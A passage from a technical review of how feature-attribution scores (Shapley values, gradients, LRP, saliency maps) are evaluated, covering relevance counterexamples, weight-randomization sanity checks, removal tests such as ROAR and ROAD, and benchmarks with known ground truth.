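The experiments largely answer the objection for these two questions, but the scores may still be useful for other purposes, and the theorem need not limit an engineer who knows more about the model. In a linear model, dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the reference gives the exact slope. If the output is known never to fall as a feature rises, the direction is known without computing a score. The theorem rules out getting this information from the scores of a flexible model about which the user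 knows nothing else.

### When irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva also criticized Shapley values, using models small enough to calculate every score exactly. They compared the scores with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their recorded values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the prediction.

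Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones can have a value of zero. Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* gives the clearest example. A college predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up, based on honours status, urban or non-urban home, and field of study (humanities, arts or science). For honours students, the prediction is always 1. For other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 0 for those in humanities or science.

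For an urban honours student in science, the model predicts 1, and only honours status matters to that prediction because the other two features can take any value without changing it. But if every combination of values is equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.50 for the field of study. An engineer who checked inputs in order of absolute Shapley value would start with the field of study, where an error would be harmless, and leave honours status until last.

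The score for honours is zero because its effects on the expected prediction cancel exactly when averaged over all orders in which the features can become known. The average prediction over all students is 17/12. If nothing else is known, learning that the student has honours lowers the expected prediction to 1. If the field of study is already known to be science, the same fact raises it from ½ to 1.

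The scores also depend on predictions for students quite unlike this one. If the 4 and 7 become 2 and 3, nothing changes for honours students, but the ranking does:

| Feature | Score with 4 and 7 | Score with 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such problems are by examining every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. In more than 99% of these functions, at least one irrelevant feature had a nonzero score. A checker cares about the order of the scores, so it might matter more that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in more than 55% of the functions and had the largest score in 1.9%.

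*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of this last kind. The output is 1 when $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0. Changing any one of the first three to 0 would flip the output, while changing $x_4$ would do nothing. Yet the Shapley values are about −0.12 for each of the first three and 0.17 for $x_4$. These values are exact, so better sampling wouldn't help. The paper also proves that functions with these defects exist for any number of features above two or three.

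In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answered the objection that yes-or-no functions are a special case by giving examples with more than two classes and features that take more than two values. They also showed that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include an irrelevant feature, so relevance agrees with what an attacker would need to change.

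A better reply is that Shapley values divide up the difference between this prediction and the average one, here $1 - 17/12 = -5/12$. Knowing that a student studies science rules out the predictions of 4 and 7, which lowers the expected prediction, so a negative score for the field of study is reasonable. This justifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't help the checker, who needs to know how this student's prediction would change if one entry were wrong.

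The critics have since tried to repair the scores. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) keep Shapley's formula but trace the problem to $v(S)$, the value assigned to each set of features. They replace the expected output with a value based on sufficiency. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the set $S$ is sufficient and 0 when it isn't, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In the four-feature function, the first three features score ⅓ each and $x_4$ scores 0. The repair takes more computing time. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) found ordinary SHAP scores faster to compute than two logic-based alternatives.

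Even a repaired score would not show which inputs to check first. Relevance depends on whether any permitted value could change the prediction, however unlikely that value is as an error. The score also gives little information about combined errors. If the student's honours status is wrong, the prediction drops to 0, but if the field should also have been arts, it rises to 7. So although the field of study is irrelevant to the original prediction, it becomes the next input to check if the honours entry proves false.

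### Small changes and direct queries

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem about complete and linear methods doesn't apply to it. For the four one-feature models at $x = 5$, the gradients are 0, 0, 10 and 8, which equal the changes in output from an error of 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient gives the exact change in output for any change in input that stays within one linear piece.

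A gradient does not reliably predict how the output changes beyond the nearest bend in the model. Suppose the true value in these models is 0 instead of 5. Multiplying the gradients by 5 predicts output changes of 0, 0, 50 and 40, but the real changes are 200, 2, 2 and 0. The contributions are right in this case because the reference value happens to be the true value. In a flexible class of models, the nearest bend can be arbitrarily close to the case, so a gradient's prediction is guaranteed to be right only for changes too small to reach that bend.

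Gradients are even less informative for models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of such functions as an example of a nontrivial but uninformative explanation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the case with random noise added, and LIME both use a wider area around the case. But the size of that area depends on the software's settings and may have little to do with the errors that an instrument or data pipeline makes.

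Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a plainer approach, which is to decide what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. To learn whether the output varies with feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$, a tester changes the feature to several values in that range and looks at the outputs. If the model is flat there, all the outputs agree, so the test never raises a false alarm and its specificity is 1. It can miss a real variation that falls between the chosen values. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with $n$ runs can detect variation of scale $\varepsilon$ with

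$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The test needs 29 runs to reach a sensitivity of 95% when $2\varepsilon / L\delta$ is 0.1, and 299 when it is 0.01. Steeper models, wider ranges and smaller effects all increase the number of runs, $n$. The formula also requires an upper bound on steepness, and for a large network a tester may have only a very loose one, which increases $n$ further.

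Testing each feature with several replacement values is practical for a single important case. Testing 50 features of one patient record with 29 values each takes 1,450 runs. Meta's comparison of two periods takes 20 million runs with one replacement value per feature, and would take 580 million with 29. Testing combinations of features takes even more runs, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

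An engineer who knows which errors are plausible can often use fewer runs. If a faulty pipeline sends either zero or a value ten times too large, the engineer only needs to try corrections that would undo those two faults. The average change in output, weighted by how likely each correction is, directly gives the harm $H_i$ in the checking formula. The replacement score is calculated the same way but tries only the reference value.

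## Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

Some attribution methods produce scores that depend on the input and the network's architecture but hardly at all on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an engineer retrained a model on corrected data, such a method would give nearly the same list of inputs to check as before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomization checks to find these methods.

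### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The tester computes a heatmap for an image using the trained network, randomizes the output layer, and computes the heatmap for the same image again. The tester then randomizes the layer below as well, and continues down until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact, and repeated the work on small networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and pictures of clothing.

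In the second check, the tester shuffles the training labels so they are unrelated to the images, then trains a network with the same architecture until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can do this only by memorizing, so it does no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same scores as one trained on the real diagnoses, the scores could not reflect any relationship between scan and diagnosis.

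Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They calculated it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used two image measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and HOG similarity, which correlates edge directions. Gradient heatmaps compared with random noise averaged within 0.002 of zero on all of these measures, so a clearly higher value means that the two maps have something in common.

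The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also barely changed. On an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, Guided Backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a fully random one. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

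The claim that these maps never changed was somewhat too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their rerun, though, randomizing the last layer, which determines the prediction, still did not change the Guided Backpropagation map.

In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after randomization stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

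A heatmap can show an object's outline even if the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform region they are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there, and it changes where the image has an edge. A random filter therefore produces a heatmap resembling an edge drawing, which people can easily mistake for an explanation when the edges belong to the right object.

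### Why some propagation rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in most of the methods that replace the gradient with a propagation rule of their own, including common forms of LRP. The clearest case is the rule that passes back only positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+}\, R_k$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. In matrix form, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix sends every vector in the same direction, so the later layers can change only the overall scale of the scores, and normalizing the heatmap removes that.

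Suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the split is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. If it all starts on the second neuron, the split after three layers is 0.496 and 0.504, so opposite starting points lead to nearly equal scores.

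In a deep network, this makes the scores almost independent of the class they are meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two, where 1 means identical, was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the affected methods would give practically the same pixels to check for "cat" as for "dog".

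Negative contributions can prevent the collapse. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference, was the only modified method to avoid it, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed too. Using different LRP rules for the upper and lower layers, as Samek and colleagues do, helped only partly. In the network VGG-16, random weights changed how strongly each region scored but not the details within it. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative values on the backward pass, which is not a linear operation, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

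Newer methods can still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the weights left the maps from its SplitLRP method almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores of the inputs. If so, the maps may still be informative, but they don't show which inputs to check first.

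### The result depends on how one compares

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail the weight check on the same scores, depending on how they are compared. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, repeated the check on MNIST, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black reference, black pixels score zero in both the original and randomized models, which pushes the rank correlation between the models' absolute scores close to 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. When they kept all the pixels and the signs of the scores, it fell to 0.

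Part of the order in a top-k list comes from the image alone. These lists usually rank scores by absolute size, because an error can do harm in either direction, and the absolute scores of trained and random networks have a correlation of 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attribute this to Integrated Gradients multiplying by the distance from the reference, which tends to give brighter pixels higher scores even if the gradients are random. Their conclusion that the scores of trained and random networks are uncorrelated is therefore too generous for a top-k list.

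*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result also depends on the measure in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table compares scores before and after randomizing all the weights, averaged over 28 cases. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.10 of their top tenth.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
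| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout, from attention weights | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE, from randomly masked copies | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE does badly on cosine similarity because its maps are so smooth that any two of them look alike as vectors. The other two columns show no relation between its rankings before and after the network lost what it had learned. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures, but the paper's own overlap figures don't support that. More than a fifth of the method's top tenth stayed the same after the network had lost everything it learned, over twice the chance level.

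SSIM has the opposite fault, since it rewards noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two heatmaps, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out, a method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so some of their success in the check may have nothing to do with the weights. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and in the original experiment their SSIM was among the highest, alongside Guided Backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing.

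### When similar heatmaps are right

A trained network and a random one should sometimes produce similar heatmaps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both may highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmap is known and should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the heatmaps from a network trained to 77% accuracy highlighted the espresso, while the random network's covered both photographs.

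On this evidence, Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer the gradient. But training for a new task can change every layer, so their result is compatible with the finding that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the last layer. Someone using the scores to choose which inputs to check needs them to depend on the whole computation behind a prediction, but the result shows only that they depend on something the model learned.

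Randomizing the upper layers also preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel whatever weights the upper layers have, so its score should stay at zero. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for a neuron with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs, one with activations at least five times as strong as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's is larger is at most about 6%.

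Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, can help preserve a network's output when that layer's weights are randomized. In the network ResNet-34, randomizing one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should barely have changed. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than gradients in a removal test, which alters the highest-scoring regions and measures how much the output falls. They would use randomization only to check whether the weights affect the heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

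### Repairs and recent reruns

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) offer two repairs and recommend randomizing from the input upwards or comparing only with a fully random network. One repair, Smooth MPRT, averages the scores over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the advantage that noise gives a method. This strongly raised the SSIM of gradient methods, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

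Efficient MPRT doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each heatmap into $B$ bins by value and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_b$ is the fraction of scores in bin $b$, $e$ is the trained network's heatmap, and $\hat e$ is the random network's. A positive $q$ means the scores became more disordered, as Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method. None of the ten methods they tested was best on every task, and none reached the level of pure randomness.

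This repair avoids the bias of SSIM, but the entropy doesn't depend on which feature has which score, and that is the information a checker needs most. If three features score 5, 2 and 1 in the trained network and 1, 5 and 2 in the random one, $q$ is zero even though the feature to check first has changed.

*Playing the network backward* (2026), another recent rerun, is useful mainly for how it handles the comparison. It leaves out SSIM and reports rank correlation and HOG similarity over 565 images. In its fully random ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and an approximate form of SHAP switch on and off, so both methods returned constant maps, which the paper counts as having zero similarity. That convention is reasonable, but the value is low because the network had stopped responding to its input.

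*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients scores for a trained weather model with those for five random versions of it. It also compares the random versions with each other, which provides a baseline for similarity that most such tests lack. The trained model's scores always resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. So the architecture alone produces some similarity, and training reduced it.

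*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a transformer called HiT layer by layer and found little similarity between the scores before and after. This shows that the scores change with the weights. The paper also took it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses, but the scores could change in this way and still be wrong both times.

### A shift that the network cancels

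Kindermans and colleagues turned the question round and looked for scores that change when the function does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the bias of each first-layer neuron from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$. The shift then cancels:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have identical weights and give the same output for corresponding inputs. In the experiment, MNIST pixels ran from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same heatmaps for both networks, while gradient times input, a standard form of LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gave different ones. Few changes affect Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps, so it is unsurprising that the method passes this test after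 failing the other two.

A change of units can also reorder the scores for a table of sensor readings, even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose a model predicts wear on a machine as $0.5T + 3L$, where the temperature $T$ is 20 °C and the load $L$ is 5. With zero as the reference, the contributions are 10 and 15, so load ranks first. If an engineer converts the temperature to kelvin and adjusts the constant to match, the model becomes $0.5T + 3L - 136.575$ and still predicts 25. With zero still as the reference, the contributions are now 146.6 and 15, so temperature ranks first.

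The reference causes the problem in this example. Zero kelvin is a different temperature from zero Celsius, and if the engineer converts the reference to 273.15 K, the scores return to 10 and 15. The same applies to a demonstration by Kindermans and colleagues, who chose a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the heatmap of a digit. Integrated Gradients failed with both a black and a zero reference, but applying the same shift to the reference image would have restored the original scores. Gradient times input has no adjustable reference, so the only way to protect its scores is to keep the encoding fixed.

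### What passing allows

Engineers should not use a method that fails the weight-randomization test to choose which inputs to check, if randomizing the weights changed the model's output and the test compared the rankings themselves. The method would send them to the same inputs regardless of how the model used those inputs. A careful tester runs the test on the model in question, compares top-k lists, and uses several random networks to see how much overlap the architecture produces by itself.

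Passing the test shows at most that the scores respond to the weights. Random noise can pass without responding to them, and a score that ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order can also pass. For example, in the linear model $f = 8x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, with equally likely errors of equal size in each feature, the gradient correctly ranks $x_1$ first. A score defined as one divided by the gradient gives 0.125, 0.33 and 1, so it ranks $x_3$ first, even though an error in $x_3$ does the least harm.

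If random weights change the coefficients to 2, 9 and 4, the gradient's new ranking has a correlation of −0.5 with its old one. So does the reciprocal score's, because reversing both rankings doesn't change their rank correlation. This is true for any weights and any number of features, so a check based on rank correlation always gives the best and worst orders the same result. The reciprocal score also passes the input-shift test, because the shift doesn't change the gradient.

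## Does removing the top-ranked inputs change the output most?

A score that ranks features in exactly the wrong order can pass a randomization check, but it should fail a removal test. In this test, the tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a blank value, then the next, and so on, recording the output after each step to plot a deletion curve. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from a fully blank input and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is right, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly.

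Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary of a deletion curve, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the case after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of steps. Testers average the result over many cases.

A model computes $f = 10\max(x_1, x_2) + 6x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are duplicate sensor readings and $x_3$ is a third reading. All three readings are 1, and the blank value is 0.

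| Ranking | Deletion curve | AOPC (higher is better) | Insertion curve | Mean output (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 16, 16, 10, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 10, 16, 16 | 10.5 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 16, 10, 10, 0 | 7.0 | 0, 6, 16, 16 | 9.5 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 16, 16, 6, 0 | 6.5 | 0, 10, 10, 16 | 9.0 |

The first ranking has the best insertion result and the worst deletion result because inserting either duplicate restores the 10 units, but removing them requires blanking both duplicates.

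### A blank input is an unfamiliar input

The output may also change just because the model has never seen an input with blanks in it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels held most of the information.

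In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant regions of a brain scan and left the tumour visible. Their network had correctly found the tumour in the original scan, but it switched to "healthy" on the altered one. The errors consistently leaned towards "healthy", a kind of systematic shift called missingness bias.

Replacement scores, LIME and SHAP also rely on altered inputs, so a removal test may reward a method for making the same alterations as the test. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a classifier of film reviews. A method that deletes one word at a time scored best when the test deleted words, and one that substitutes likely words scored best when the test did the same. When the test replaced unimportant words with padding, a method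 that uses padding scored best, though it had come last in the other tests. Ju and colleagues conclude that removal tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods. That is too sweeping if the engineer cares about the effect of the specific alteration, but it is a fair objection to tests that replace inputs with an arbitrary blank.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top fraction with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the result. A good ranking should leave the new networks with low accuracy. They tested 18 ways of scoring on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies:

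| Ranking used for removal | 10% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 72.89% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 69.35% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 69.24% | 10.41% |

When 90% of pixels were removed, choosing them with any of the three standard methods lowered accuracy less than choosing them at random. Choosing them with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad lowered it far more. Both methods compute scores for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did no better than random selection.

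Hooker and colleagues write that the standard methods did worse than random removal at every level, but their figures show Guided Backpropagation doing slightly better than random in all three collections when 10% of pixels were removed. The standard rankings kept the signs of the scores, so pixels with large negative scores ranked as least important. Ranking by squared scores, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute size, made these methods slightly better than random. This result is the relevant one for choosing which inputs to check, because a top-k list usually ranks by absolute size.

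Part of the success of the best methods may come from the shape of what they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds, neither of which used the model. With half the image gone, accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid block. They then blurred attribution maps, which can't add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter improved it in 74.

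*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on the small CIFAR-10 images. When Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) chose which pixels to remove, accuracy stayed high until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed too.

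### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures how well new networks perform without the removed features, but an engineer needs to know how the deployed network uses them. In the earlier example, the deployed model uses only the first of two identical columns. Removing that column and retraining doesn't reduce performance, because the new model uses the copy.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one that produced the scores. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR more cautiously, as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

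The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR show the difference well. Each case has 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is nonzero for only four features. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, in proportions given by $d$, and each also has its own separate noise $\epsilon$. When the 12 features without signal were removed first, the existing linear model soon lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until those 12 were gone. A linear model fitted to these data generally gives weight to the 12 features as suppressor variables, like the interference channel described earlier. The early fall in accuracy therefore reflects real use of those features, although Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false alarm.

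Song and colleagues prove that a ranking can do better on ROAR while containing less information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two random bits. A rule that always removes the first bit makes the label unpredictable and gets a perfect ROAR score, whichever bit the network or the attribution method treats as important.

### Removal with realistic filling

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the blanks, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. To measure this effect, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the positions of the removed pixels, without any colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for full images. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left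 or the right, a good method blanks out the object, but the network can still answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad result.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, the software solves for their values together. Filling pixels this way makes the removals much harder to detect.

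When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods in tests that removed the top pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with their ranking in tests that removed the bottom pixels first. Filling the pixels realistically raised the correlation to 0.61. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four methods in one order and the best in the other with the fixed colour, but the best in both with realistic filling.

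Filling in the removed pixels also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the top pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the bottom pixels were. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which takes 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes. This makes ROAD more useful than ROAR for checking a deployed model, but it still gives smooth maps better scores. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

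### Calibration for missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's response to blanks without retraining the model. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on blanked and on clean inputs:

$$B = \sum_c \bar p_{\text{blank}}(c) \log \frac{\bar p_{\text{blank}}(c)}{\bar p_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

If a model predicts "tumour" for half the clean scans but only a tenth of the blanked ones, $B$ is about 0.37. $B$ is zero when the two frequencies match.

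MCal replaces the model's raw class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are chosen so that the corrected prediction for an input with blanked features matches the model's original prediction for the clean input. The fitting problem is convex, so a standard optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Fitting a separate correction for each fraction of blanked features worked better than using one correction for all fractions.

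The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced the bias $B$ from 0.170 to 0.009. MCal often left less bias than retraining on blanked inputs, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Using one model type's built-in support for missing values increased the bias on two of the table datasets, so that support is not a safe alternative. After MCal corrected the model, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans better preserved its prediction on their own.

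The bias measure $B$ compares only class totals, so it can miss changes to individual predictions. If blanking turned ten tumour predictions into "healthy" and ten healthy ones into "tumour", $B$ would be zero. The correction also uses the original prediction as its target, even when the blanks cover the tumour. A low $B$ is therefore weak evidence that the model handles individual blanked cases correctly.

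### Tests in which the truth is known

Researchers can avoid removing inputs by building a task in which they know the relevant features. Designing the data doesn't guarantee that a network will use the intended features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

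A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of highlighted pixels that were relevant with the share of relevant pixels that the method highlighted.

| Method | Result in AttributionLab |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as reference, failed with a wrong one |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on how software divided the image into patches |
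| DeepSHAP | Found the relevant pixels, but failed at telling positive from negative contributions |
| Grad-CAM | Passed for positive contributions, the only kind it shows |

The wrong reference for Integrated Gradients was black, a common default, and the true background was a very dark grey. All the relevant features were equally important in this test, so passing the test doesn't show that a method can rank them by importance.

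Zhang and colleagues also checked the removal tests against the known truth. They made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Under this condition, the correlation between a test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Without the unpredictable responses, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.42, so unfamiliar inputs explain only part of the disagreement between the tests and the true ranking.

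In the standard numerical task of *ChaosMining* (2024), networks learned formulas with one to ten relevant features alongside 100 noise features. The plain gradient usually placed more of the relevant features at the top of its ranking than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or replacement did. Integrated Gradients ranked the features less well even though its scores were closer to the correct values than the gradient's.

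The gradient also did best in most of the image tests, where a small picture lay on a larger background. Replacing whole patches did better when the background was a photograph of flowers and the small picture was always in the centre. In audio tests with one useful channel out of ten, Integrated Gradients did worst, perhaps because it used silence as its reference.

All the methods did better when the network predicted better, partly because the benchmark defines the truth by the formula and not by the network. If a poorly trained network relies on a noise feature, a faithful method will give that feature a high score, and the benchmark will count that score as a mistake. But an engineer would want that feature on the list, because errors in it affect the predictions.

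### Agreement with people and between tests

Ju and colleagues argue that human annotations can't substitute for known truth, because agreement with them doesn't show that a score is faithful to the model. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time, mostly with little loss of confidence. A person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful score for many of these answers would give it little weight. Disagreement with annotators therefore doesn't count against a score, and agreement may only mean that the score looks sensible.

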